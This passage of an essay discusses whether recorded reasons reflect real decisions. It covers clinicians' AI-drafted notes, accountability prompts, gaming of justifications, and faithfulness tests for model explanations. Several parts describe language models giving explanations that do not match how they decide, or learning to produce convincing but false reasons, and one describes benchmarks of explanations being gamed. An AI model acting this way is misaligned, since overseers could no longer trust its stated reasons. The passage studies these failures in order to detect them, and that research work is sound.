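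But clinicians also made the text longer. In sections with any hedging before or after the rewrite, hedging words rose by about 49% and total words by about 55%, so the new text was no more hedged per word than the old. The list of hedging words also included common words such as "or" and "if". Still, more sections became less certain (3,440) than more certain (2,516). The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

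Doctors also hedge for reasons other than doubt. One clinician at Irvine had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis was wrong. Others said they wrote out their thought process partly because billing required it. A hedge in the final note may therefore express real uncertainty or be a precaution against a lawsuit.

#### Complaints online

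Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, analysed 484 comments from Reddit forums for health workers. One discussion was titled "AI generated A&P are hot garbage" (A&P is the assessment and plan section of a note). In another, a commenter reported leaving most of these sections as the AI had written them.

Such comments are good evidence of what annoys people but not of how often it happens. The researchers were not trying to count opinions, and they searched for discussions containing phrases such as "correct the note", which people are more likely to use when something has gone wrong. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* (2025) were much happier, and 16 of their 19 comments about using the tool in future were positive. Some said an upgrade had stopped it from repeating diagnoses in the assessment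 and plan, and that it had got better at grouping information by problem. These are improvements in layout, and a well-organised plan can still leave out the reasons behind it.

#### Whose reason it is

A scribe can also supply a reason that the doctor never had. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial wrote that the software "jumped to conclusions that were not my own". If a doctor signs such a draft, her note contains a reconstructed reason, one that a model generated for her decision. At Davis, doctors made no changes to 15% of the 960 drafts that had editing data. Many of those drafts may have been fine, but a later reader can't tell which of the reasons in them the doctors actually had.

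Writing the record may also affect the decision. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026) argue in *AI Scribes* that clinicians work out what matters and test their ideas as they write, much as software engineers say about their decision records. They say the effect of handing this work to a program is largely unexplored. In one project they cite, experts thought that about one in six AI-drafted assessments of patients awaiting anaesthesia would make clinical decisions worse.

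## How asking for a reason changes the decision and the reason given

Suppose the insurer starts requiring anyone who pays a late claim to write a reason that the whole team can read. A handler might read the next hospital letter more closely and refuse a claim she would have paid last week, or she might pay the same claims and write better notes. The files would look more careful either way. To find out which had happened, the insurer would have to compare the team's payments with those of a team that didn't have to give reasons.

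### A prompt on antibiotic prescriptions

Medical researchers have made this comparison for antibiotic prescribing. Viruses cause most coughs and colds, so antibiotics rarely help, yet doctors often prescribe them. Telling doctors about the guidelines has had only modest effects, perhaps because many already know them. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013), the plan for a large trial, describes another approach, called accountable justification.

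When a clinician orders an antibiotic for something like a cold, an alert summarises the guideline against it. If she still wants to prescribe, she is asked to type her reason in her own words. The alert warns her that the reason will go into the patient's record, where other clinicians can read it. If she leaves the box empty, the record will state "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancels the order, she doesn't have to write anything and that sentence isn't added.

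The researchers expected the alert to work in several ways. It reminds the clinician what her profession recommends, and she may care what colleagues think of her reason. It also makes prescribing more work than not prescribing, which could reduce prescriptions without anyone thinking harder about a patient. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* (Wang and Groene, 2020), a review of 17 studies, classifies accountable justification by this extra work, as a change in the effort an option takes.

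The prompt showed no benefit in a pilot at one Chicago clinic. Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, randomly assigned 28 clinicians to different combinations of the prompt and two other measures, one of them a monthly email comparing them with the clinic's lowest prescribers. Over a year, inappropriate prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% of visits among clinicians with the prompt, and from 29.4% to 5.9% among those without it. After adjusting for each clinician's earlier habits, the odds of an inappropriate prescription were practically the same with the prompt as without it (odds ratio 0.98).

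But the pilot was too small to show whether the prompt changed prescribing. The clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions in total that year, and the result is compatible with the prompt cutting the odds of an inappropriate prescription by more than half or more than doubling them. Persell and colleagues suspect that everyone prescribed less because they knew they were in a study, or because clinicians who shared a clinic influenced one another. All the clinicians had also taken a short course on the guidelines.

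*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the larger trial, which assigned whole practices so that colleagues with and without the prompt would not work side by side. Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell by 18 percentage points in practices with the prompt (from 23.2% to 5.2%) and by 11 in the control practices (from 24.1% to 13.1%), so the prompt accounts for about 7 points of the fall in practices that had it.

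Without the control practices, the researchers might have credited the prompt with all 18 points. The Tennessee clinics that began requiring an indication for antibiotics had no comparison group, so their smaller improvement in following guidelines may have had other causes.

The 7 points were a real change in what clinicians did, but the effect did not last. Over the year after the researchers switched off the prompts, inappropriate prescribing rose to about 10% in the practices where clinicians had been giving reasons and fell to about 12% in the control practices, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. Clinicians who had become convinced that they were prescribing too much would probably have kept prescribing less, so the clinicians in the study seem more likely to have been responding to the prompt.

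Because the prompt depended on the diagnosis entered, clinicians could also avoid it by recording a cold as a bacterial infection. In the pilot, the researchers compared the mix of diagnoses at 3,276 visits in the year before the trial and 3,099 during it, and found no sign of such misrecording. Neither trial was designed to measure whether the reasons clinicians typed were their actual reasons.

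### A button that needed no reason

Doctors in another trial could more easily avoid giving a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure at 15 American primary care clinics. The alert suggested starting a blood pressure drug or raising the dose, and doctors had to respond before they could continue. They could accept the suggestion, override it and choose a reason from a list, or click "remind me next visit", which required no reason.

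The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and put it off with the reminder button 182 times (14.6%). In 18 of those 182 cases, the doctor put it off again at a later visit.

Samal and colleagues say doctors may have used the button to avoid justifying themselves. They also suggest that some doctors found the advice useful but had more urgent concerns, and the trial took place during the pandemic, when many patients were returning to in-person visits. The numbers fit either explanation. Still, doctors gave a reason about four times as often as they used the button, so most of them weren't trying to avoid giving one.

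The listed reasons were easy to give, though. Apart from "other", the options were all promises to measure the blood pressure again, review the chart, talk to the patient or order a different dose. Doctors chose one of these promises in 661 of the 742 overrides. The researchers take this as a sign that doctors had read the recommendation and had good clinical grounds to wait. That may be too generous, since the prescribers in Slight and colleagues' study broke most of their promises to monitor patients.

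The alert also came too early, appearing as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, often before she had a decision to explain. One doctor wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". A reason given before the decision can only be a guess about what the doctor will decide, or a way to close the window.

Even so, doctors who saw the alert ordered what it recommended more often than those who didn't (49.9% of cases against 34.6%), and their patients' blood pressure improved more. They placed many of these orders outside the alert, so a doctor could dismiss it with a token reason and still follow its advice later. But the alert also provided clinical information and a ready-made order, so the trial can't isolate the effect of asking for a reason.

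### Before the decision or after it

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed psychology experiments on accountability, the expectation that one will have to justify oneself to others. They found that accountability often fails to improve judgement. People tend to think harder and more self-critically if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what the audience wants to hear. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, and asks how people reached the decision instead of how it turned out. People who learn only afterwards that they must explain a decision tend to defend it.

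A warning that people will have to justify a decision may need to come before they see the evidence. In *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983), Tetlock gave people the evidence in a criminal case and varied its order. People who never had to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew before they started reading that they would have to justify it did not make this mistake. But people who only learned this after reading the evidence did, even though they had not yet given a verdict, presumably because the early evidence had already affected how they interpreted the rest.

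The effect of expecting to explain a view depends on whether people know what their audience thinks. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked people for their views on controversial political issues. People who expected to explain themselves to someone whose views they knew shifted towards those views. People who didn't know their audience's views considered more sides of the question. If they had already committed themselves to a view, they produced more thoughts defending it.

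Clinicians could expect the antibiotic prompt before they decided what to prescribe, even though it appeared only after they ordered the drug. The course at the start had told them about it, and after a few patients they would have known exactly when it would appear. The alert also made clear what the audience wanted. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, knowing what the audience wants should produce conformity more than careful thought, and the researchers wanted conformity on antibiotics for colds.

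An insurance claims handler who must give reasons for her decisions may choose the decision that is easiest to defend. If she knows that her supervisor dislikes late claims, she may refuse a customer who claimed late after seven weeks in hospital. A model trained on her decisions and notes would then learn the supervisor's preferences instead of the handler's judgement, which the insurer had hoped to record.

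Having to give a reason can also push people towards options that are easy to justify. Itamar Simonson showed this with consumer products in *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989). Suppose one brand is cheaper and another is better. Adding a third brand that is slightly worse than the better one in every way tends to make the better one more popular, although it should not affect the choice between the first two. The effect was stronger among people who expected to justify their choices, because they could say that the better brand clearly beat the third.

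Looking for reasons can make a judgement worse even without an audience. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams. Among students who only rated the jams, the average correlation with trained tasters' ratings was 0.55. Among those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, it was 0.11. Wilson and Schooler argue that the students who gave reasons concentrated on qualities that were easy to put into words and let these change their opinion. Experts may be less vulnerable because they have a better vocabulary for their field. But asking for reasons would be most likely to disturb the judgements that experts, like the Bridgewater investors, struggle to put into words.

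### Why people write something other than their reason

Rationale gaming means writing a reason to pass a check, earn a reward or avoid blame, rather than to explain the decision truthfully. The doctors in Riyadh who typed "CCCC" to get past a warning did this crudely. More careful gaming does more damage to a record because, unlike "CCCC", readers can mistake it for a real reason.

Some people give false reasons to help someone else past a check. Wynia and colleagues (2000), in *Physician Manipulation of Reimbursement Rules for Patients*, surveyed 720 American doctors about what they told insurers. Of these, 39% said that in the previous year they had at least sometimes exaggerated how ill a patient was, changed the diagnosis on a bill, or reported symptoms the patient didn't have, so that the insurer would pay for care the doctor thought necessary. Since the doctors were admitting to deception,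 the true figure may be higher. These doctors may still have had good reasons for the treatment that the insurer's rules did not accept.

Money can have the same effect on a larger scale. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals a set price for each patient based on the diagnosis. A 1988 reform changed many of these prices sharply. In *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005), Leemore Dafny found that hospitals moved patients into the diagnosis codes whose prices had risen most. She found little sign that they admitted more patients with those conditions or treated them more intensively. Some of the new codes may have described real complications that hospitals had not recorded before, but this is still a clear case of an incentive that changed the records and left the work much as it was. Companies that pay experts for each written reason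 would create a similar incentive, and models rewarded for convincing reasons can learn to respond in the same way.

There is less evidence on avoiding blame, and most of it is testimony, such as that of the clinician who had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" as legal protection. In the kidney trial, some doctors dismissed the alert with comments such as "Not PCP", meaning they weren't the patient's primary care physician. Such a comment may be true and a good reason to leave the decision to someone else, but it also shifts responsibility to that person. To judge it, a reader would need to know who was treating the patient's blood pressure.

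#### Hiding a forbidden reason

American lawyers can reject a certain number of potential jurors without explanation, but not because of race. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1986, a lawyer accused of this has had to give the judge a race-neutral reason. Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton tested how reliable such reasons are in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (2007).

Researchers asked college students, law students and practising lawyers to imagine that they were prosecuting a Black defendant and could reject one more juror, choosing between two. A prosecutor might reasonably worry about either one. The first was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the second was a businessman who was sceptical of statistics, which the prosecution planned to use. The researchers used photographs to vary which juror was Black and which was white, and kept everything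 else the same.

Participants rejected the journalist about three-quarters of the time when he was Black and about half the time when he was white. They rarely mentioned race when they explained the choice. They could cite the journalist's articles or the businessman's doubts about statistics, depending on whom they had rejected.

Each of these explanations cites a true fact, and for many participants it was probably the real reason. The difference between three-quarters and a half means that race changed the choice for roughly one participant in four, but the explanations don't show which ones. A judge, who sees one lawyer reject one juror, has even less evidence. Sommers and Norton could detect the effect only because they had many decisions on the same case with race switched.

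It is also unclear how many participants knew that race mattered to them and hid it. Others may have sincerely believed that they were worried about the newspaper articles, much as the shoppers believed they had chosen their stockings for the knit. A model trained on the records would learn from both groups to treat Black jurors differently and give a respectable reason for it.

### When the reasons will train an AI

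Employees whose reasons will train an AI have another motive, because the finished system may replace them. The best-documented dispute so far is over Meta's attempt to record its staff, although the company was mainly collecting actions rather than reasons.

Meta's Model Capability Initiative software ran on work-related apps and websites, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted its models to get better at things like using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. In a separate memo, the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described a further aim, which was for agents to do most of the work while people directed and reviewed them, and for the agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene".

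Interventions are closer to what this kind of training needs than clicks are, but like the insurance archive, they don't include the expert's reasons. If a handler stops an agent from paying a claim, the recording shows that she opened the hospital letter and pressed "hold". The agent can't tell from this whether she doubted the letter or the amount. To find out, the company would have to ask her.

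Meta did not initially let staff opt out. *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* demanded that the company stop collecting the data for AI training, and complained that employees who asked about privacy reviews had not been given any completed ones. In May, when Meta was about to cut a tenth of its workforce, flyers in several American offices called it an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", and staff in Britain began trying to form a union, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). Heise's *After protests* reported that some employees repeatedly ignored the request for consent and others found device settings that disabled the program.

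In June, Meta allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes and to apply for full exemptions. The memo gave no criteria for approving exemptions (The Next Web, *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*). Pauses protect privacy, but the gaps they leave in the data won't be random, because people were meant to use them for sensitive tasks, which in many jobs would include the cases that call for the most judgement.

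Meta had promised to use the recordings only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. It then discovered that far more of the company could access the data than it had intended. The exposed material included private conversations and "people and performance data", according to internal documents quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it. By September, more than 1,800 people had signed the petition and the programme was suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), citing Business Insider. Meta said participation would be optional if the programme returned, but had not explained whether it had trained any models on the data.

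People writing down their reasons care more about who might read them than about the extra clicks. A claims handler might admit to an AI team that she pays small claims to avoid paperwork, but she wouldn't want her manager to read it. If she can't be sure who will see her reasons, it is safest to write them all as if her manager will.

#### The incentive to withhold

An employee can withhold a reason much more easily than she can stop software from recording her mouse, since she would have to switch the software off and her employer could notice. For example, a handler who always calls the hospital's discharge desk when the dates look odd can write "customer in hospital, documents checked". This is true and would satisfy an auditor, but it leaves out the odd dates and the call, which are the details most useful for training a model. Experts omit many steps even when they are trying to help,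 so an employer would have trouble telling deliberate omissions from unintentional ones.

An expert who withholds her knowledge may not gain much on her own, because the company can get the same knowledge from a colleague. Withholding works better for someone whose knowledge is rare, or for a group that agrees to hold out together. Sarah O'Connor argued in The Straits Times that experienced workers in jobs that are hard to codify will have more bargaining power than they expect, and that some trade unionists are already discussing how to use it. She compared this to the early 20th century, when the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches to record what workers knew. Managers then used the results to tell workers exactly how to do their jobs and how fast, and strikes broke out. Taylor could see the work he was timing, but a company needs an expert's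 cooperation to record knowledge that is in her head.

No one seems to have measured and published how often employees hold back or water down their reasons because an AI will learn from them. Employees have an obvious motive and the opportunity to do this, but many people also like explaining their work, and some would be glad to hand over the dull parts.

#### The employers' case

Employers can reasonably argue that an AI agent needs examples of real work to be useful to the people working with it. Meta's spokesperson made this argument for the recordings, and Mark Zuckerberg said that the models "learn from watching really smart people do things", as Common Dreams reported. O'Connor mentions Ford, which rehired veteran engineers when its automated quality systems performed poorly and had them help train the systems. She also says employees who take part might gain tools that suit their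 work, more interesting roles, and higher pay if the company does well.

A company can't get candour by requiring it. An insurer could also argue that it has always been entitled to ask why a handler paid a claim, and that customers and new colleagues benefit from the answer. That is a good argument for requiring a justification, but a weaker one for expecting it to be candid. Meta seems to have learned something similar when it moved about 6,500 employees into AI training roles. Staff called this "the draft", and six weeks later the company told them that it would "defer to each individual's choice", according to The State of AI's *Meta Drafted Thousands of Engineers Into AI Training* (2026), citing a memo obtained by Business Insider.

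The Irish Times described staff being pushed to communicate in a form that AI can harvest. These staff may well write clearer messages, with fewer references that only a close colleague would understand. But they are also writing for a permanent audience that may include their manager, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that people in this position will say what they think the audience wants to hear. They are unlikely to write "It was under my limit and I wanted it off my desk", even when that is the real reason.

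## Testing a recorded reason against the decisions it explains

A claims handler who pays small claims to clear her desk probably won't admit it in the file, but her supervisor can check the reason she did write against what she does. If she paid because the customer was in hospital, she should also pay other customers who were in hospital, and she would have refused this one if they had just been on holiday. If she promised to confirm the dates, there should be a phone call. Her account of her reasons should also be more accurate than a colleague's guess. The supervisor can test each of these expectations, though a false reason can pass any of the tests.

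### Predicting other decisions

A colleague reads the paid claim, then some other late claims, and predicts what the handler decided on each, first without her note and then with it. The first round is necessary because a colleague who knows the office well would correctly predict many of her decisions even without the note. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes the same two steps for language models that explain their own answers.

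Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If the colleague gets 12 of 20 claims right without the note and 16 with it, the gain is (0.80 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.5, so the note removed half of his errors. A gain of 0 would mean that the note didn't help, and a negative gain would mean that it misled him.

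The result depends heavily on which claims the insurer picks. In the old archive, illness and small claims always went together, so a note about the hospital would predict the handler's payments perfectly even if she cared only about her limit. The insurer needs claims on which the two rules give different answers, such as £9,000 for a customer who was in hospital and £500 for a healthy one who forgot. Even an honest note can fail to predict a handler's decisions if she treats similar claims differently from day to day.

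Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on short descriptions of people and situations, asking, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease. Five other models then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that usually differed in one or two details. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, seeing the tested model's explanation raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, a gain of 0.11 to 0.37 on the formula above. Explanations helped most with diabetes (0.43) and least with moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit (0.06). In the ten models checked, 6% to 15% of explanations left all five predictors wrong. The tested models' inconsistent answers accounted for only part of the prediction errors. For one model the gain was 0.36, but a predictor that knew that model's usual answer to every question would have reached 0.78.

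*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran the two-step test with people as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which looked at mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended prompts, found that the models' ordinary explanations didn't help anyone predict them. Explanations from models with extra training helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. A claims file full of letters and photographs may be more like those prompts than like a tidy list of a patient's symptoms.

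### Changing the facts

The insurer can test whether the hospital stay mattered to this payment by giving the handler the same claim with a holiday in place of the stay, mixed in with her other work so that she doesn't recognise it. If she refuses to pay, the stay probably made the difference. Removing the hospital letter would be a worse test, since she might refuse only because nothing in the file explained the delay.

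If she still pays, her note may be false, or she may have had two reasons that were each enough. A handler who pays when customers have been ill, and also pays anything under her limit, will still pay this claim if the insurer changes only one of those facts. The insurer would have to change both to see that either one mattered.

The insurer should also change facts that the note leaves out. It could keep the hospital letter and raise the claim to £2,100. Mayne and colleagues found such an example in GPT-5.2. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Sommers and Norton's experiment with jurors' race worked the same way, but they needed many people's decisions because someone who sees the same case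 twice will usually notice.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

A model that starts afresh each time has no memory of the last file, so researchers can delete words from it and run the model again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, proposed two scores based on this. Sufficiency is how much of the model's confidence in its decision survives when it reads only the cited evidence. Comprehensiveness is how much confidence it loses when it reads everything except that evidence. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, define both so that they run from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

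sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(whole file) − p(cited evidence only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(whole file) − p(file without cited evidence))

Suppose the insurer trains a model on its old claims and has it read the file on the burst pipe. Here p is the probability the model gives to the decision it reached on the whole file.

| What the model reads | Probability of "pay" |
| --- | --- |
| Whole file | 0.90 |
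| Hospital letter only | 0.80 |
| Everything except the hospital letter | 0.75 |
| Amount only | 0.70 |
| Everything except the amount | 0.65 |
| Nothing | 0.60 |

If the stated reason is the hospital letter, its sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.90 and its comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. If the stated reason is the amount, its sufficiency is 0.80 and its comprehensiveness is 0.25. The letter is therefore the better reason by sufficiency, but the amount is better by comprehensiveness.

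Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two scores and a third can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of score is not neutral and must be justified by the setting. Their example is the American lender, who must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal. At the insurer, sufficiency suits an auditor who wants to know whether the letter alone would have led the model to pay, and comprehensiveness suits one who wants to know how much the payment depended on the letter.

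The bottom row of the table shows that the model gives "pay" a probability of 0.60 even with nothing to read, so a reason that cites no evidence would have a sufficiency of 1 − (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.70. Carton and colleagues rescale the score so that an empty reason gets 0. This lowers the hospital letter's score from 0.90 to (0.90 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.67.

All of these figures describe the model. The handler may never have opened the letter, even if the model relies on it completely.

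### Human reasons in six datasets

Carton and colleagues used the scores to examine human reasons, which nobody seems to have done systematically before. The reasons were words or sentences that supported an answer, in texts such as film reviews and comments on Wikipedia. With RoBERTa, the most accurate of their four models, comprehensiveness ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 across the six datasets. Sufficiency was 0.77 for a set of sentence pairs and 0.85 for a reading test. These middling scores were awkward because many researchers had treated human reasons as the standard for judging a model's reasons.

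Some low scores came from annotators' mistakes. One annotator, marking the evidence that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, left out the album's title, which gave a sufficiency of 0.005. In another case the model was at fault. The text described a man who "sits" on a couch, the claim was that he was "laying" on it, and the annotator correctly marked the contradiction. Sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that the two words conflict. A friendly Wikipedia comment in which the annotator had correctly marked nothing scored 0.971, but only because the model classified a blank comment as harmless.

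The choice of model also changed the scores. In five of the six datasets, the same human reasons had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with much simpler and generally less accurate models. Scores also kept changing during training after accuracy had levelled off. A model trained on whole texts may be less confident when given only a handful of words because that input is unlike the texts it was trained on. On the reading test, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the human reasons, despite the sufficiency of 0.85.

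None of this shows whether the annotators reported their own thinking faithfully. They were marking evidence for an answer. For one set of film reviews, nobody had marked reasons, so Carton and colleagues used a program to derive them from people's ratings of individual phrases.

Later studies have mostly added to the doubts about the scores. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text*, used 99,125 passages that cancer data specialists had highlighted in pathology reports to show where a tumour had started. Sufficiency was similar to the earlier results. Comprehensiveness was lower, which is unsurprising because the highlights covered only about 4% of the text. For common cancers, sufficiency was higher and comprehensiveness lower than for rare ones. The specialists probably didn't highlight rare cancers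 any worse, so Metzner and colleagues attribute the pattern to the model being more confident about cancers that appeared often in its training data.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that sufficiency reflects how the surrounding words affect the model more than how informative the reason is. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had four language models mark the words that explained their answers. Hiding those words affected the models' answers at least as much as hiding the words people had marked. In news stories about forced labour, people tended to mark words about workers' experiences, while models marked more figures, places and procedures. Both kinds of words can be good evidence, but the words a person marks may be a poor guide to what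 the model used.

The scores are also easy to game. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a trick that relies on detecting when text has been removed from a model's input. On a set of medical trial reports, the trick raised one method's comprehensiveness score from 0.13 to 0.61 without changing the model's accuracy.

### Keeping a promise

A reason that commits the writer to do something is easier to check. If the handler writes "will confirm the dates with the hospital", the insurer can look for the call. Slight and colleagues checked whether doctors who overrode drug warnings and promised to monitor the patient had done so. About a third had. The researchers counted a promise as kept only if the patient was tested by a deadline, which was 3 days for methotrexate and 12 weeks for lithium, so a methotrexate test on day 4 counted as a broken promise. A doctor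 independently reviewed 80 of the charts and agreed closely with the pharmacist who had read all of the study's charts, which suggests that the rules were clear, but not that the deadlines were right.

A kept promise is evidence that the writer meant it and wasn't just getting past a prompt, but it doesn't show why she made the decision. A handler who pays small claims to save time may still call the hospital as promised, particularly if she knows that someone checks. If she doesn't call, she may only have forgotten.

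Many reasons provide no prediction to test, and some provide one only under a certain condition. The handler wrote in her decision journal that she would change her mind if the hospital couldn't confirm the dates, so that entry remains untested as long as the hospital confirms them.

### Beating an outsider's guess

A handler's note may predict her decisions only because anyone in the office would have written the same thing. To check this, the insurer asks a colleague who has seen her other decisions, but not her note, to guess her reason. Another colleague then uses the guess to predict her decisions on the same 20 claims. Suppose he gets 15 right, compared with 16 for the colleague who had her note and 12 when no reason was given. The guess helped almost as much as the note, so most of what looked like self-knowledge was available to an outsider. The remaining difference of one claim could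 easily be chance.

People choosing homes and films passed a test like this when Morris and colleagues compared them with observers who had seen all their choices. Mayne and colleagues ran a similar test on models, replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced a larger gain, but only by 2 to 4 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes, which is almost nine-tenths as much. Each substitute came from a model explaining its own answer rather than the other model's. A model that had studied many of the other model's decisions might have done better.

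A writer who does better on this test than a well-informed outsider knows something the outsider doesn't. If she does no better, her note may still be true. For example, if she faithfully applies a company rule that everyone knows, her colleagues will guess her reason correctly.

### What agreement and high ratings measure

Asking a second expert whether the reason is a good one is much easier, but it doesn't show whether that reason moved the handler. Two handlers might mark the same letter as the ground for paying, or a reader or a language model might give the note nine out of ten, but they are comparing the note only with the file and their own idea of a good reason. Handlers trained in the same office would probably all cite the hospital stay, even if every one of them pays according to the limit.

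DeYoung and colleagues point out that a model's agreement with human reasons measures plausibility but doesn't establish what the model relied on, which is a question of faithfulness. The annotators in their datasets agreed well with one another, from 0.62 to 0.85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is good evidence that people share an idea of what supports an answer. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate speech, also scores plausibility and faithfulness separately.

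Experts can also disagree when both report their reasons faithfully, because one handler may have paid because of the illness and another because the damage was well documented. Brandl and Eberle recruited three annotators to mark evidence about climate claims, and the annotators' agreement was only 0.36, on material that was often ambiguous. In one of their other datasets, the annotators received the correct answer and marked the words that supported it, so their reasons were justifications by design.

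High ratings are still useful if the insurer wants to know whether a payment was justified. To judge faithfulness, a rater would need other evidence, such as the handler's decisions on similar claims.

### Do good reasons amount to an explanation?

Wang applies a similar distinction to language models that give reasons for people's decisions. Wang argues that predicting a decision and producing a convincing reason for it don't amount to explaining it, because a much less insightful system could do both. One program could predict the handler's payments from patterns in the archive, and another, given the prediction, could write a suitable reason. The predictions might be accurate and the reasons might read well without the system having identified why she pays. A model could also repeat familiar psychology or learn which reasons its raters like.

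Wang wants researchers to specify what a model is supposed to have discovered, such as a rule or a preference, before they credit it with an explanation. They should then find evidence that bears on the discovery, show that the simpler systems would fail the same test, and limit their claim to the people and tasks they studied. For example, if a model attributes someone's choice between gambles to a dislike of losses, researchers could present the same outcomes as gains and see whether the choice changes.

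Wang considers the strongest opposing view to be that an accurate prediction with a psychologically plausible reason is already enough. The results from Mayne and colleagues support a better reply, because they tested what the reason itself contributes. A reason added only for show need not help anyone predict the next decision, but most of the explanations came from models whose reasons did help on average, and helped more than another model's. An insurer that wants to predict what an agent will do with a £9,000 claim may not need anything more from an explanation.

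That reply works for prediction, but it doesn't settle Wang's question. The models in those tests were explaining their own answers, whereas a model explaining the handler's payments is an outsider. A reason can also predict well because it happens to occur alongside the real one, as illness and small claims did in the archive. The insurer would have to test the model's reasons on claims where the two rules disagree and change the letter and the amount. It would also have to compare the results with those for reasons from a writer who knew only that she had paid. If the model's reasons did better, then by Wang's standard the insurer could say that the model had explained how this handler treats late claims, but not that it can explain people's decisions in general.

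## Training models on recorded or reconstructed reasons

An insurer that wants to train a model on its handlers' notes has to decide whether the model should write the reason before or after the decision. It also has years of decisions with no recorded reasons, and it could use another model to supply them.

### The order of reason and decision

Call the case x, the reason r and the decision y. Training adjusts a model so that it gives a higher probability to the text in its examples. Here p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the decision after reading the case, and p(y|x,r) is the probability it gives after reading both the case and the reason. The insurer could train the model to raise any of these:

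- Decision only: p(y|x)
- Reason, then decision: p(r|x) × p(y|x,r)
- Decision, then reason: p(y|x) × p(r|x,y)

The two products are equal in theory, because each is the probability of this reason and this decision occurring together. A model that had learned the handlers' habits perfectly would produce the same mix of notes and payments in either order. But real models learn imperfectly from a limited archive. They also write one word at a time, and each word can depend only on the text before it, so a reason written after the decision cannot affect it.

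Take the £9,000 claim from a customer who spent all 60 days in hospital. Suppose the model has learned to decide by the limit rule but to write notes about illness. If it decides first, it might give "pay" a probability of 0.30, and nothing it writes afterwards can change that. If it writes the reason first, the probability of paying is an average over all the reasons it might write:

p(y|x) = Σᵣ p(r|x) × p(y|x,r)

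If the model writes "customer in hospital" 90% of the time, then pays in 80% of those cases and 20% of the others, its overall probability of paying is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The calculation has two terms because the model's decision now depends on the note it has written.

When the decision comes before the reason in the training target, the p(y|x) part is exactly what the model would have learned from decisions alone. The p(r|x,y) part trains it to write the kind of note handlers write after such a decision. A model can get very good at writing these notes without changing how it decides, just as a handler can learn what to write in the reason box.

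Training may not work out so neatly in either order. Even when the note comes after the decision, the same internal numbers, called weights, produce both, so learning to write about hospital letters might make a model take more account of those letters when it decides. A model that writes the reason first can still ignore it. Every ill customer in the archive had a small claim, so the model could write "customer in hospital", decide by the size of the claim and match every example.

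### Results with and without reasons

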